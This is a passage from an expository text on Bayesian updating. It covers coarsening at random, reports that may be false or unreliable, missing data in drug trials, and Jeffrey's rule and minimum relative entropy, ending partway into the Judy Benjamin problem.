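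The shortcut misses some cases. Suppose there are five possible worlds and six possible reports, arranged in a grid with two rows and three columns. In two of the worlds the true reports are those in one row, and in the other three they are those in one column. No world's list of true reports contains another's. But under CAR, each report has the same probability of being made in every world where it is true, and these probabilities must add up to 1 in each row and each column. All six would then total 2 by rows and 3 by columns, so CAR is impossible. Jaeger turns this kind of double counting into a complete test, which compares two lists of worlds, with repeats allowed. If every report is true equally often in both lists, the lists must be equally long. If no report is true more often in the first list than in the second, and some report is true less often, the first list must be shorter.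 CAR is possible, with every world and every report keeping a positive probability, exactly when all pairs of lists pass.

### Procedures that satisfy the condition

The equations show whether a suitable protocol exists but not how anyone would come to follow it. Grünwald and Halpern describe a natural procedure, which they call CARgen:

1. Fix a collection of partitions of the worlds, and a probability for each partition.
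2. Draw a world from the prior.
3. Draw one of the partitions, without regard to the world.
4. Report the cell of that partition that contains the world.

Each partition works like a question with exactly one true answer. Suppose the woman's friend knows where her keys are and tosses a coin to decide whether to answer "Are they in the house?" or "Are they in a room with a desk?" His four possible answers overlap, since "in the house" and "in a room with a desk" are both true of the study. Naive conditioning is still safe because, wherever the keys are, he gives each true answer with probability 1/2, the chance that its question comes up. If he says "in the house", the probability that the keys are in the study rises from 0.2 to 1/3, just as it would if that had been the only question.

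In general, CARgen reports U with the same probability in every world in U. This probability is the total probability of the partitions that have U as a cell. The friend could choose the question by flipping a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, but he must not look at the answers before choosing.

CARgen cannot reproduce the blunt jailer. To report "b will die", it would need a partition with {w_a, w_c} as a cell. The only other cell would be {w_b}, so it would sometimes have to report that b will live, which the blunt jailer never does. Grünwald and Halpern therefore extend the procedure to one they call CARgen*, which can throw a reading away:

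1. Fix a collection of partitions and their probabilities, as in CARgen. Also give each cell of each partition a discard probability, chosen so that the total probability of a discard in one round is the same number q in every possible world, with q less than 1.
2. Draw a world from the prior.
3. Draw one of the partitions, without regard to the world, and find the cell that contains the world.
4. With that cell's discard probability, throw the cell away and return to step 3, keeping the same world. Otherwise report the cell and stop.

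The constraint on q ensures that CAR holds. Let r be the probability that a single round ends with the report U. It is the same in every world of U, because it depends only on which partitions contain U and on U's discard probabilities. The procedure might report U in the first round, or in the second after one discard, and so on, so the total probability is r × (1 + q + q² + ...) = r/(1 − q). Since r and q are the same in every world of U, this total is too, as CAR requires.

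A jailer can behave exactly like the blunt jailer by drawing names from a hat. He puts the three names in the hat, draws one, and looks up whether that man will die. If so, he announces it. If not, he puts the name back and draws again. Exactly one of the three men is spared in every world, so each draw leads to a redraw with probability 1/3. When a is spared, the jailer names b with probability 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ..., which is 1/2.

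Grünwald and Halpern prove that CARgen* generates all the distributions that satisfy CAR and no others. Gill and colleagues had been looking for such a procedure. Their own proposal resembles a game of twenty questions, in which an experimenter narrows down the truth with yes-or-no questions, choosing each one based on the answers so far. The experimenter stops at a random point that depends only on those answers, then reports all of them. This procedure always satisfies CAR, but Jaeger shows that it generates the same distributions as CARgen, so it too cannot generate the blunt jailer's distribution.

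CARgen* can generate more than CARgen, but Jaeger doubts that this is useful, because the discard probabilities have to balance. Suppose that the hat holds four slips, two with b's name and one each for a and c. The jailer now names c with probability 1/3 when a is spared and with probability 1/2 when b is spared. After he says "c will die", a's chance of living is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5, so the naive answer of 1/2 is wrong again. The friend with the biased coin does not have this problem. Jaeger proves more generally that if a procedure still satisfies CAR however someone changes the probabilities of its random steps, without making any possible outcome impossible, then it can generate only what CARgen can. Statisticians call this stronger property coarsening completely at random.

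The same distributions also come from what Jaeger calls honest procedures, and only from those. An honest procedure uses no more information about the actual world than it finally reveals. The jailer with the hat is not honest in this sense, since he may discover that prisoner a will live, keep quiet about it, and then name b.

Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An algorithmic and a geometric characterization of coarsening at random*, object that using a fair coin takes no delicate tuning. They give a procedure that generates all CAR protocols without balancing probabilities. It uses collections of reports, possibly with repeats, in which every world belongs to the same number k of reports. A partition is such a collection with k = 1, and the blunt jailer's three reports form one with k = 2. The procedure picks a collection at random, without regard to the world, and then picks one of its k true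 reports with equal probability.

The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides agree that CAR fails if the coin is biased. Gill and Grünwald also find that their own procedure has a serious limit, because the value of k it needs can grow exponentially with the number of worlds, at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and so on, each the sum of the two before it). For one list of five reports about five worlds, the only CAR protocol makes one report with probability 3/5 when it is true, another with probability 2/5, and the other three with probability 1/5. With nine worlds, the denominator can be 34. People are unlikely to follow such a protocol by accident, and Gill and Grünwald accept that people will rarely have a good reason to assume CAR without also assuming the stronger property. So a listener who faces overlapping reports should look for something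 like CARgen, in which nobody saw the answer before choosing the question.

### Patients who drop out

CAR came out of statistics, where the problem is usually to learn the prior from a large number of reports. In "Inference and Missing Data" (1976), Donald Rubin asked when an analyst can ignore the process that made some data go missing, and called the condition he found "missing at random". Daniel Heitjan and Rubin extended it in "Ignorability and Coarse Data" (1991) to any data that narrow the truth to a set of values, such as a rounded figure or a survival time known only to be longer than the study. Jaeger notes that Dawid and Dickey had proposed similar conditions independently.

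If CAR holds, the probability of receiving the report U is g × P(U), where g is the probability that the report is made in a world where it is true. For a batch of reports, these probabilities multiply, giving a product of the g's, which concerns only the protocol, times a product of the P(U)'s, which concerns only the facts. As long as the g's and the prior can vary independently, an analyst comparing hypotheses about the facts can drop the product of the g's.

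Grünwald and Halpern adapt an example from Scharfstein, Daniels and Robins (2002). Researchers give a new drug to a group of patients every week, and measure each patient's blood pressure before and after the study. A world is one possible change in a patient's blood pressure. If a patient stays to the end, the researchers learn the exact change, so the report is the set containing only that world. If a patient drops out, they learn nothing, so the report is W, the set of all worlds. That report is true in every world, so CAR requires it to be equally probable in every world. This means patients must be equally likely to drop out whatever their change in blood pressure would have been.

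Suppose 1,000 patients start a trial of a drug that would help 500 of them. If 30% of those it would help and 30% of the others drop out, the remaining patients are 350 who improved and 350 who did not, and the researchers correctly estimate that the drug helps half of those who take it. But patients may be more likely to leave if they feel no better. If 10% of those the drug would help and 50% of the others drop out, the remaining patients are 450 who improved and 250 who did not. Researchers who assume CAR will then conclude that the drug helps 64% of patients. Grünwald and Halpern illustrate this practical danger with a study, discussed by Scharfstein and colleagues, in which physicians judged that the effect on the dropouts was very different from the effect on those who stayed.

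Data can be missing at random even when there is a reason they are missing. In an example of Jaeger's, a clinic gives every patient one test and gives a second only to those whose first result is positive. Whether the second result is missing depends only on the first result, which is always reported. Among patients who tested negative, the clinic omits the second test whatever its result would have been, so CAR holds. CAR would fail if doctors skipped the second test for patients who looked healthy and left no record of why.

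### Whether reports can refute the condition

The researchers cannot tell from their own data whether CAR holds. In the trial with unequal dropout, they see 450 patients who improved, 250 who did not and 300 who left. They would expect the same figures if the drug helped 9 patients in 14 and 30% dropped out both among those it helped and among those it didn't, which would satisfy CAR. A larger trial would not help, because the expected proportions are the same under both explanations. To distinguish between them, the researchers would have to find some of the dropouts and measure their blood pressure.

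Gill and colleagues proved that for any finite set of worlds and any frequencies of the reports, some prior and protocol that together satisfy CAR would produce exactly those frequencies. They summed up the result as "CAR is everything".

Grünwald and Halpern answer that "sometimes CAR is nothing", and the example of the tactful jailer shows how both slogans can be true. Suppose that a statistician has records of many such conversations, with the jailer naming b half the time and c half the time, but no records of who lived. CAR can explain these records in two ways. Perhaps b and c each receive the pardon half the time and a never does, so the jailer never has a choice of name. Or perhaps a always receives it and the jailer tosses a coin. Because the two reports overlap, every CAR explanation gives a's pardon a probability of 0 or 1. The statistician cannot rule these explanations out from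 the records, but prisoner a can, even before the jailer speaks, because he knows that the governor drew the name from a hat.

In the theorem of Gill and colleagues, the prior can take whatever value makes CAR hold. But someone who is updating already has a prior and is not free to change it to suit the protocol. Grünwald and Halpern say that Gill and colleagues were well aware of how restrictive CAR is, and the mathematics in the two papers is consistent.

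Jaeger's *Ignorability for categorical data* shows that if an analyst doesn't know the prior but restricts it to some family of distributions, for instance by assuming that two features are independent, a large enough set of reports can count against CAR. The test is reliable only if the restriction is correct. The result of Gill and colleagues also requires the number of possible reports to be finite. They conjectured that it would hold more generally, but Cator's *On the testability of the CAR assumption* (2004) gives counterexamples.

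### Arguing from the mechanism

Since the data will rarely settle whether CAR holds, researchers have to argue for or against it from what they know about how the reports arise. This is hard because CAR is a condition on probabilities, and people tend to think about causes. In *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to state the condition in terms of causes for missing data. They start from a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and modify it to allow for causes that stop operating when a value is missing. Under a technical assumption that links the diagram to the probabilities, the data are missing at random exactly when the modified diagram contains no paths of certain kinds.

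Even specialists who set out to assume CAR can get it wrong. *On Causal Inference for the Survivor Function* (Baer, Ertefaie and Strawderman, 2025) reviews work on how a treatment affects survival. Each patient has two potential survival times, one with the treatment and one without. Researchers can observe at most one of them, and may lose touch with the patient before observing either. Several earlier papers stated conditions that were supposed to imply CAR, but Baer and colleagues show that they do not. Some assume, for example, that among patients with the same background the choice of treatment is independent of each survival time separately, whereas CAR requires it to be independent of the two together. Baer and colleagues work out exactly what CAR requires here. For their own estimates, they assume a related condition that applies first to the choice of treatment and then to the loss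 of contact. They also point out that neither condition is necessary for estimating the survival curves, so the earlier estimates may be sound even where the claim about CAR was mistaken.

Calcagnì, Consiglio and colleagues (2026) reject CAR from the start in *Non-ignorable fuzziness in granular counts*, which studies measurements of gene activity that count fragments of RNA. Some fragments match more than one gene, so the result is a vague count, in which each possible number has a rating for how well it fits. They assume that a vague count is more likely to arise when it gives the true number a high rating. CAR then fails except in special cases. In a small example with true counts from 0 to 3 and two possible reports, one of the reports has a probability of 4/5 if the true count is 0 and 1/5 if it is 3. This difference follows from their assumption about reporting rather than from the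 data, but the assumption is reasonable because the ratings would be of little use if they had no bearing on which report arises.

*Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (Bertarelli and Gardini, 2026) uses data from PASSI, an Italian health survey in which people say how many cigarettes they smoke a day. The answers pile up at multiples of 5 and 10, with a large spike at 20. A woman who smokes exactly 20 will say so whether or not she rounds, while a woman who smokes 17 will say 20 only if she rounds to the nearest 10 or 20. The answer "20" is therefore more probable in some of the worlds that allow it than in others. Naive conditioning, which treats the answer as meaning only "somewhere between 10 and 30", gives too little weight to exactly 20.

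Bertarelli and Gardini instead model the rounding together with the true cigarette counts, and let the tendency to round depend on how much a person smokes. Public health agencies commonly define heavy smoking by a threshold of 20 cigarettes a day, so estimates of how many people smoke heavily depend on how much the people who answered "20" really smoke.

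## Reports that may be false

The jailers and dealers in the examples so far chose which truths to tell, but they never lied or made mistakes. Witnesses, thermometers and medical tests are sometimes wrong, so a space for their reports must include runs in which the agent hears U although the actual world is outside U.

Suppose a hiker in a village wants to know whether the bridge ahead is closed. Half the villagers always tell the truth, and the other half answer every yes-or-no question by secretly flipping a coin. She cannot tell the two kinds apart. Let H be the proposition that the bridge is closed, with a prior of 1/2. She asks a villager, who says it is closed.

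If her space contains only the facts, she can use this answer only by conditioning on H, which raises H's probability to 1. If the bridge is actually open, she has given the actual world a probability of zero, and no later conditioning can raise it. Rescorla (2016), in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, argues that the rule should allow conditioning on a false proposition, but allowing it still leaves the actual world with a probability of zero.

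A second space adds the reports. It has a fixed hit rate, which is the probability that a source reports H when H is true, and a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the probability that it does so when H is false. A villager's hit rate is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and his false-alarm rate is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With a prior of 1/2, his report of H raises the probability of H to 3/4.

A third space also records which kind of villager he is, as one more fact about the world.

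| Bridge | Villager | Says "closed" | Says "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | truthful | 1/4 | 0 |
| closed | flips a coin | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| open | truthful | 0 | 1/4 |
| open | flips a coin | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The runs in which he says "closed" have total probability 1/2, and those in which he says "closed" and the bridge is closed have total probability 3/8. The probability that the bridge is closed, given that he says so, is therefore (3/8)/(1/2), which is again 3/4.

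### When a report can stand in for the fact

Conditioning on a report of U gives the same posterior as conditioning on U exactly when the report has the same positive probability in every world of U and probability zero outside U. (As before, worlds with a prior of zero don't matter.) Under this condition, the common probability cancels, as it did for accurate reports. Conversely, conditioning on U gives every world outside U a posterior of zero, and conditioning on the report does the same only if the source never makes the report in those worlds. The posteriors inside U then match only if the report is equally likely in every world of U, which is the coarsening at random condition.

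For a single proposition H, this means the false-alarm rate must be zero, while the hit rate can be anything above zero. If a smoke alarm misses half of all fires but never rings without one, there is certainly a fire when it rings.

Even a low false-alarm rate can matter a great deal when H is improbable. In *The Art of Learning*, Konek describes a woman who takes an HIV test but thinks the probability that she has the virus is only 0.001. The test has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Conditioning on a positive result gives a probability of about 0.019 that she has HIV, whereas conditioning on the reported fact, that she has HIV, would give 1.

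### Asking the same villager twice

The hiker's two larger spaces agree after one answer because a villager's honesty doesn't depend on whether the bridge is closed. The hit rate is an average over the two kinds of villager, weighted by the probability of each kind if the bridge is closed. The false-alarm rate is also an average over the two kinds, but weighted by their probabilities if the bridge is open. When honesty is independent of H, the two sets of weights are the same, so she needs to know only the village average.

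Using the average can give her the wrong probability when honesty and H are correlated. Suppose the person she meets is truthful with probability 0.8 if the bridge is closed and 0.2 if it is open, perhaps because honest people leave the village when they can. She still has a 1/2 chance of meeting a truthful person, but the hit rate is now 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the false-alarm rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The answer "closed" therefore raises the probability of H to 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69, rather than 0.75.

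Now go back to the original village and suppose that she asks the same man again, and he again says "closed". If she treats 3/4 as a fixed hit rate that applies independently to each answer, she gets

(3/4)² / ((3/4)² + (1/4)²) = 9/10.

In the space that includes what kind of man he is, the probability that he answers "closed" twice is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8 if the bridge is closed and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 if it is open. The probability of H is therefore 5/6.

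The second answer is weaker evidence than the first because the first changes the probability that he is truthful. If the bridge is closed, his first answer raises that probability to 2/3, so he repeats the answer with probability 5/6. If the bridge is open, his first answer was false, so he is flipping coins and repeats it with probability 1/2. The first answer was three times as probable with the bridge closed as with it open, but the second is only 5/3 times as probable. A space with fixed rates uses a ratio of 3 for both answers.

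The figure of 9/10 would be right if she had asked two villagers whose honesty was independent. With only one man to ask, she would need the same answer three times to reach 9/10. The fixed rates are further off when a man contradicts himself. If he says "closed", "open" and "closed", he must be flipping coins, so the probability of H goes back to 1/2, but the fixed rates give 3/4.

Representing the man's reliability does not help if she then ignores how it is connected to H. After his first answer, H has a probability of 3/4 and he is truthful with probability 1/2. If she keeps only these two numbers and treats them as independent when he answers again, she gets 9/10, the same wrong answer as before, because she has forgotten that the bridge must be closed if he is truthful. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) points out that this shortcut, which is common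 in simulations of social networks, also makes the order of the reports matter. With the villager, "closed, closed, open" gives about 0.69 and "closed, open, closed" gives 0.67, though both should give 1/2.

Merdes and colleagues accept that the correct method puts all the reports into one model, but they doubt that people can use it. Nobody knows in advance everything a source will say, so a person would have to remember every report and recalculate from the beginning. They also call learning about reliability in the full model "epiphenomenal", since the initial level of trust already determines how any set of reports will affect the probability of H. This seems too strong, because the hiker's initial opinions determine the result partly through what each answer would teach her about the man.

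### How an implausible answer counts against its source

Suppose instead that the bridge is rarely closed, so that H has a prior of 1/10, and that 40 hikers each ask one villager. The bridge is closed for 4 of them. Two of these 4 meet truthful villagers and hear "closed", and the other two meet coin-flippers, one of whom says "closed". The bridge is open for the other 36. Half of them meet truthful villagers, who say "open", and the other 18 meet coin-flippers, 9 of whom say "closed". So 12 hikers hear "closed". The bridge is closed for 3 of these 12, and 2 of the 12 asked a truthful villager.

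The villager's answer has therefore raised the probability of H from 1/10 to 1/4 and lowered the probability that he is truthful from 1/2 to 1/6. A truthful villager says "closed" only when the bridge is closed, so he says it with probability 1/10, while a coin-flipper says it with probability 1/2. The answer is five times as probable from a coin-flipper, which makes it evidence that the villager is one. In the first version of the story, both kinds of villager were equally likely to say "closed", so her trust stayed at 1/2.

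The rise in the probability of H already allows for the hiker's loss of trust. If she first lowered her trust to 1/6 and then used that figure to discount the answer, she would count the answer's implausibility twice and give H a probability of about 0.13. She should use her new level of trust when she judges his next remark on another subject. If he tells her that the inn is full, and she had given this a probability of 1/2, she should raise it to 7/12. With fixed rates she would raise it to 3/4, as if he had said nothing odd about the bridge.

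If she finds that the bridge is closed, her trust in the man recovers to 2/3, and if it is open, her trust drops to zero. Her trust can also recover if he keeps repeating that the bridge is closed. With each repetition, the probability that he is truthful rises from 1/6 to 2/7, 4/9 and 8/13, while the probability of H rises from 1/4 to 5/14, 1/2 and 17/26. Madsen and co-authors compared people's judgements with a model that predicts this U-shaped path for sources who make unlikely claims. According to Merdes and colleagues, experiments suggest that people revise their belief in a claim and their trust in its source together.

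The danger of this method is that the hiker judges the villager by her own prior. If the bridge is closed and the villager is honest, she loses most of her trust in him for saying so. In simulations, Merdes and colleagues gave agents ten reports from one source about a claim that the agents initially thought as likely as not. Agents who revised their trust in the source ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of agents who left it fixed at about 2/3. The simulations used the shortcut that discards the link between honesty and H, so the result is not direct evidence against the full model. But it suggests that people gain little by judging a source only against opinions they are unsure of.

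### What an unreliable source does instead

The villagers are a special case of a model by Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. A scientist tests a hypothesis by checking one of its consequences, which holds with probability p if the hypothesis is true and with a lower probability q if it is false. Her instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it always reads correctly. Otherwise it gives a positive reading with probability a, whether or not the consequence holds. If the hypothesis has a prior of h, a positive reading raises it to

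h(pr + a(1 − r)) / ((hp + (1 − h)q)r + a(1 − r)).

Setting p = 1, q = 0 and the other three numbers to 1/2 gives the hiker's 3/4.

Bovens and Hartmann prove that, for a single consequence, positive readings from two instruments are better evidence than two positive readings from one instrument only if 1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is positive. In one of their examples, h = 0.5, p = 0.9, q = 0.1, and both a and r are 0.2. Two positive readings from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80, but one reading from each of two instruments raises it to only 0.77. A faulty instrument here seldom reads positive, so a second positive reading from the same instrument raises the probability that it works from 0.38 to 0.76.

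A second positive reading can lower the probability of the hypothesis if one instrument tests two different consequences. Suppose that h and r are both 1/2, the consequences are unlikely even if the hypothesis is true (p = 0.4 and q = 0.1), and a faulty instrument reads positive nine times in ten. The first positive reading raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.57. The second lowers it to 0.54, because the scientist now suspects that the instrument usually reads positive whatever she tests. The probability that the instrument works falls from 0.50 to 0.22 after the first reading and to 0.09 after the second.

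Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating unreliable sources as random. He shows that if they are systematically biased instead, the preference for independent sources is justified, contrary to Bovens and Hartmann's result. In the hiker's village, for example, suppose that half of the unreliable villagers say "closed" to everyone and the other half say "open" to everyone, instead of flipping coins. The hit and false-alarm rates are still 3/4 and 1/4, so one answer still gives a probability of 3/4, but hearing the same villager repeat it adds nothing.

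| Answers | Different villagers | One villager, truthful or flipping coins | One villager, truthful or biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| "closed" | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| "closed" twice | 9/10 | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| "closed" three times | 27/28 | 9/10 | 3/4 |
| "closed", "open", "closed" | 3/4 | 1/2 | impossible |

The hiker therefore needs both a variable for reliability and an opinion about how sources go wrong. Some may lie systematically. If a man is truthful with probability 2/3 and otherwise always lies, his first "closed" gives H a probability of 2/3, and it stays there however often he repeats himself, because a truthful man would give the same answers if the bridge were closed as a liar would if it were open. To distinguish these cases, she needs other evidence about the bridge or the man.

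### Background beliefs about the channel

Like the villagers' reports to the hiker, what people see and hear can be wrong. In Konek's variation of the HIV test example, the woman is so nervous that she has a 1% chance of misreading a negative result as positive. When she seems to see a positive result, the probability that it is positive is only 0.84. How much she should trust what she sees depends on how likely she already thinks she is to misread the result because of her nerves.

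Philosophers call the general claim confirmational holism, and Christensen used it in *Confirmational Holism and Bayesian Epistemology* (1992) to challenge Bayesian models of learning. As Konek explains the challenge, background beliefs always affect what a person learns from an experience, but the standard rules take what the person learned as given.

Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* develops an objection that Jonathan Weisberg published in 2009. Sabeen is about to look at a cube that is equally likely to be red or green. The lighting is normal with probability 0.9. Otherwise, trick lighting makes the cube look red or green regardless of its colour. The colour and the lighting are independent. The cube looks red, and she becomes confident that it is red. Then she notices a trick light, and her confidence should go back to 1/2.

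If she conditioned on "the cube is red", its probability is now 1, and no later conditioning can lower it. Raising the probability to only 0.95 by Jeffrey's rule does not help either. The rule changes the probabilities of "red" and "green" but keeps all probabilities conditional on each colour the same. The lighting was independent of the colour beforehand, so it remains independent, and discovering the trick light leaves the probability of "red" at 0.95.

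As with prisoner a, the remedy seems to be to condition on the report, which here is "the cube looks red". Normal lighting corresponds to a truthful villager and trick lighting to a coin-flipper. The probability of red then rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95, and drops to 1/2 when Sabeen learns that the lighting is a trick. Gallow grants that this gives the right numbers, but replies that it is "merely to move the bump in the carpet". A drug might make Sabeen misjudge even how things look to her. She would then need to condition on how the cube appears to look, and a holist could find a reason to doubt that too.

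Gallow's own rule lets the evidence depend on the background theory. If the lighting is normal, Sabeen's evidence is that the cube is red, and if the lighting is a trick, she has no evidence about the colour. She conditions separately under each theory, then averages the results using her old probabilities for the theories, which again gives 0.95. Conditioning instead on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red" would lower the probability of normal lighting from 9/10 to 9/11. The same would happen if the cube looked green, so that method fails the averaging test. Gallow shows that a bookmaker could exploit someone who uses it by selling her a $110 bet on normal lighting for $99 before she looks and buying it back for $90 afterwards.

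If trick lighting makes things look red twice as often as not, a red appearance should make Sabeen more suspicious of the light. The rule keeps the old probabilities for the theories, so Gallow adds a correction to it. Conditioning on the appearance needs no correction, because it already raises the probability of trick lighting from 0.10 to about 0.13.

Several philosophers have defended the standard rules. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong partition. Sabeen's experience bears on combinations of colour and lighting, so she should change the probabilities of those combinations. "Red in normal light" goes to 0.90, and "red in trick light" and "green in trick light" go to 0.05 each. Discovering the trick light then has the right effect. Franz Huber argues that the paradox disappears once the partition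 includes whatever the person suspects may have caused her change of opinion. Brian Miller holds that conditioning is only part of the Bayesian account of perception, and that the rest of the account can make independent propositions dependent.

Given these replies, the rules still hold, but so does much of Christensen's point, because Sabeen has to use her beliefs about the lighting before she can know which probabilities to change. The regress is less of a problem in practice, since she can stop adding layers when the remaining doubts are too small to affect her answer.

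Konek raises a harder problem: people rarely have prior opinions about the exact experience they are going to have. Suppose a man on a train feels his left arm tingle and fears a heart attack. Before the tingle, he gave a heart attack a probability of 0.001. He also thought there was a 50% chance that he had been leaning on his elbow, and that this had no bearing on whether he was having a heart attack. He had never considered how probable this particular tingle was. Under Konek's rule, he now estimates how likely the experience was in each possible world, multiplies that world's old probability by the estimate, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If his estimates are 0.99 with a heart attack, 0.1 with only a squashed elbow and 0.01 with neither, the probability of a heart attack rises to about 0.018. Leaning on his elbow is now relevant, because learning that he had done so would lower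 that probability to about 0.010.

He gets the same result as if he had conditioned in a larger space that included the tingle from the start, but he waits until after the event to fill in the part he needs. The rule does not specify where he should get the estimates. Konek regards getting them as a matter of skill and training.

It does deal with repeated experiences. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 to an earlier rule of this kind because nine identical glimpses of a coin in poor light would make a person almost certain that it had landed heads, though the last eight told her nothing new. Konek answers that after the first glimpse, she should expect the same experience again however the coin landed. The later glimpses then have nearly the same chance in every world and don't change her opinion, just as the hiker learns nothing by asking again when the unreliable villagers always give the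 same answer.

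## Reports that state probabilities

A villager's report that the bridge is closed may be wrong, but it picks out a set of worlds, which many reports do not. Suppose the woman who lost her keys asks a friend, who says he is 90% sure they are in the house. Her naive space has four worlds, and no set of them is the event that the keys have a 0.9 probability of being in the house. She therefore cannot condition on what he says, and needs either another rule or a larger space.

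### Jeffrey's rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave an example in 1968 that van Fraassen and Halpern, in *Updating Probability*, use to introduce the problem. A man examines a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes away with a probability of 0.6 that it is green and 0.4 that it is blue. There is no proposition that he has become nearly certain of and could condition on. Jeffrey's rule starts from the new probabilities themselves. If C1, ..., Cn is a partition and its cells now have probabilities q1, ..., qn, then for any event A

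P′(A) = q1 × P(A given C1) + ... + qn × P(A given Cn).

This is the law of total probability with new weights. Each cell gets its new total, and the worlds inside it keep their old relative probabilities. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one weight is 1.

The woman's prior was 0.4 for the kitchen, 0.2 for the study, 0.3 for the car and 0.1 for the office. If she adopts her friend's probability of 0.9 for the kitchen or study, she divides it between them in their prior ratio of two to one, giving 0.6 and 0.3. She divides the remaining 0.1 between the car and the office three to one, giving 0.075 and 0.025.

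To find out whether this is what she would get by conditioning on his report in a sophisticated space, Grünwald and Halpern first extend the idea of an accurate report. A report that gives probabilities to the cells of a partition is accurate if each cell has the stated probability, given that the agent receives the report. For instance, the friend's "90%" is accurate if the keys are in the house nine times out of ten when he says it.

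Even when a report is accurate, Jeffrey's rule can disagree with conditioning on the report. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the two agree exactly when, within each cell, the report is equally probable in every world (again ignoring worlds with a prior of zero). This is the coarsening at random condition applied to one cell at a time, and the proof is the same except that accuracy fixes each cell's total probability given the report. The report's probability can differ between cells, and it must differ for the report to change the cells' probabilities.

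Suppose the friend always says either "90%" or "30%". He says "90%" with probability 3/4 if the keys are in the kitchen or the study, and with probability 1/8 if they are in the car or the office. After "90%", the probability that the keys are in the house is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and after "30%" it is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.35) = 0.3. Both reports are accurate, and Jeffrey's rule is right for both. But perhaps his confidence comes from a clink that sounded like keys on a tiled floor, so that he is twice as likely to say "90%" when the keys are in the kitchen as when they are in the study. The report can still be accurate about the house, but the kitchen is then four times as probable as the study after he says "90%", so their probabilities are 0.72 and 0.18 instead of the 0.6 and 0.3 that Jeffrey's rule gives.

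Grünwald and Halpern also describe a mechanism that guarantees the condition when all possible reports concern the same partition. It draws the report first, then a cell with the probabilities that the report states, and finally a world within the cell, using proportions that are the same for every report. If a fair coin chooses between "90%" and "30%", and the kitchen is always twice as probable as the study and the car three times as probable as the office, the result is the well-behaved friend with his rates of 3/4 and 1/8. The order of the draws is only a way of building the joint probabilities and doesn't imply that the friend's words decide where the keys are. The mechanism ties the prior to the reports, since the probability of the house must be the average of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6.

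The averaging test weights each posterior by the probability of its report, which often nobody knows. Van Fraassen and Halpern use a version without weights. It requires the expected value of any quantity under the prior to lie strictly between its lowest and highest expected values under the possible posteriors, unless all these values are equal. They prove that, for finitely many worlds and posteriors, a way of updating passes this test if and only if an ideally informed agent could reach the same posteriors by conditioning in some larger space. Jeffrey's rule passes if the candlelight could either raise or lower the probability of green, but fails if it could only raise it. A doctor's way of updating fails if he says that a positive result will at least double his probability that the patient has a virus and a negative result will leave it unchanged.

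### Minimum relative entropy

Jeffrey's rule requires new probabilities for a whole partition. The physicist Edwin Jaynes imagined a case where we learn only an average. Someone throws a black die with white spots onto a black cloth several thousand times, and a camera records every throw on the same frame. The density of the film shows the average number of spots, 4.5, but not how often each face came up. A fair die would average 3.5. The problem is what probabilities the six faces should now have.

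Minimum relative entropy updating, or MRE, treats such information as a constraint, meaning a set of probability distributions that the posterior must belong to. From this set it picks the distribution P′ closest to the prior P, where the distance is the relative entropy

the sum over all worlds w of P′(w) × log(P′(w)/P(w)).

The logarithms are to base 2. The sum is zero when P′ equals P and positive otherwise. For Jaynes's die, the rule makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer, so a one has a probability of about 0.05 and a six about 0.35.

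If the constraint is that an event has probability 1, MRE gives the same answer as conditioning. If the constraint sets the probabilities of the cells of a partition, MRE gives the same answer as Jeffrey's rule. MRE can also handle constraints on conditional probabilities, averages and many other quantities, always in the naive space and without considering who might have said what. Its supporters have derived it from plausible requirements, and some conclude that it is the only reasonable way to update. Van Fraassen, who was sympathetic to MRE, described it as a rule against jumping to unwarranted conclusions and then tested it on a simple case.

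### Judy Benjamin's radio message

Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, took the character Judy Benjamin from the film *Private Benjamin*. She is a soldier in the Blue Army, which is playing war games against the Red Army. Each army's territory has a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy's patrol is lost, and she thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. She reaches her own headquarters by radio. The duty officer doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but tells her that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters Company area. Then the radio fails. What probability should she now give to being in Blue territory?

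Most people answer that the probability of Red should stay at 1/2. The officer spoke only about where in Red she would be, so Red headquarters should go to 3/8 and Red Second Company to 1/8, with each Blue quadrant still at 1/4.

MRE gives a different answer. Let b be the new probability of Blue. Nothing in the message distinguishes the two Blue quadrants, so they stay equal, while the two Red quadrants divide 1 − b in the ratio 3 to 1. The relative entropy is then

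b × log(b/0.5) + (1 − b) × log((1 − b)/0.5) + (1 − b) × K,

where K = 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.189.

The first two terms measure the change in how probability is divided between Red and Blue, and they sum to zero when b is 1/2. The third measures the change in proportions inside Red, weighted by the new probability of Red. Starting from b = 1/2, moving a little probability from Red to Blue adds almost nothing to the first two terms and reduces the third. Setting the derivative to zero gives b/(1 − b) = 2^K, which is about 1.14, so b is about 0.533. The total at this value is 0.0913, slightly less than the 0.0944 it would be if Blue stayed at 1/2.

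| Odds for headquarters, if in Red | MRE's probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
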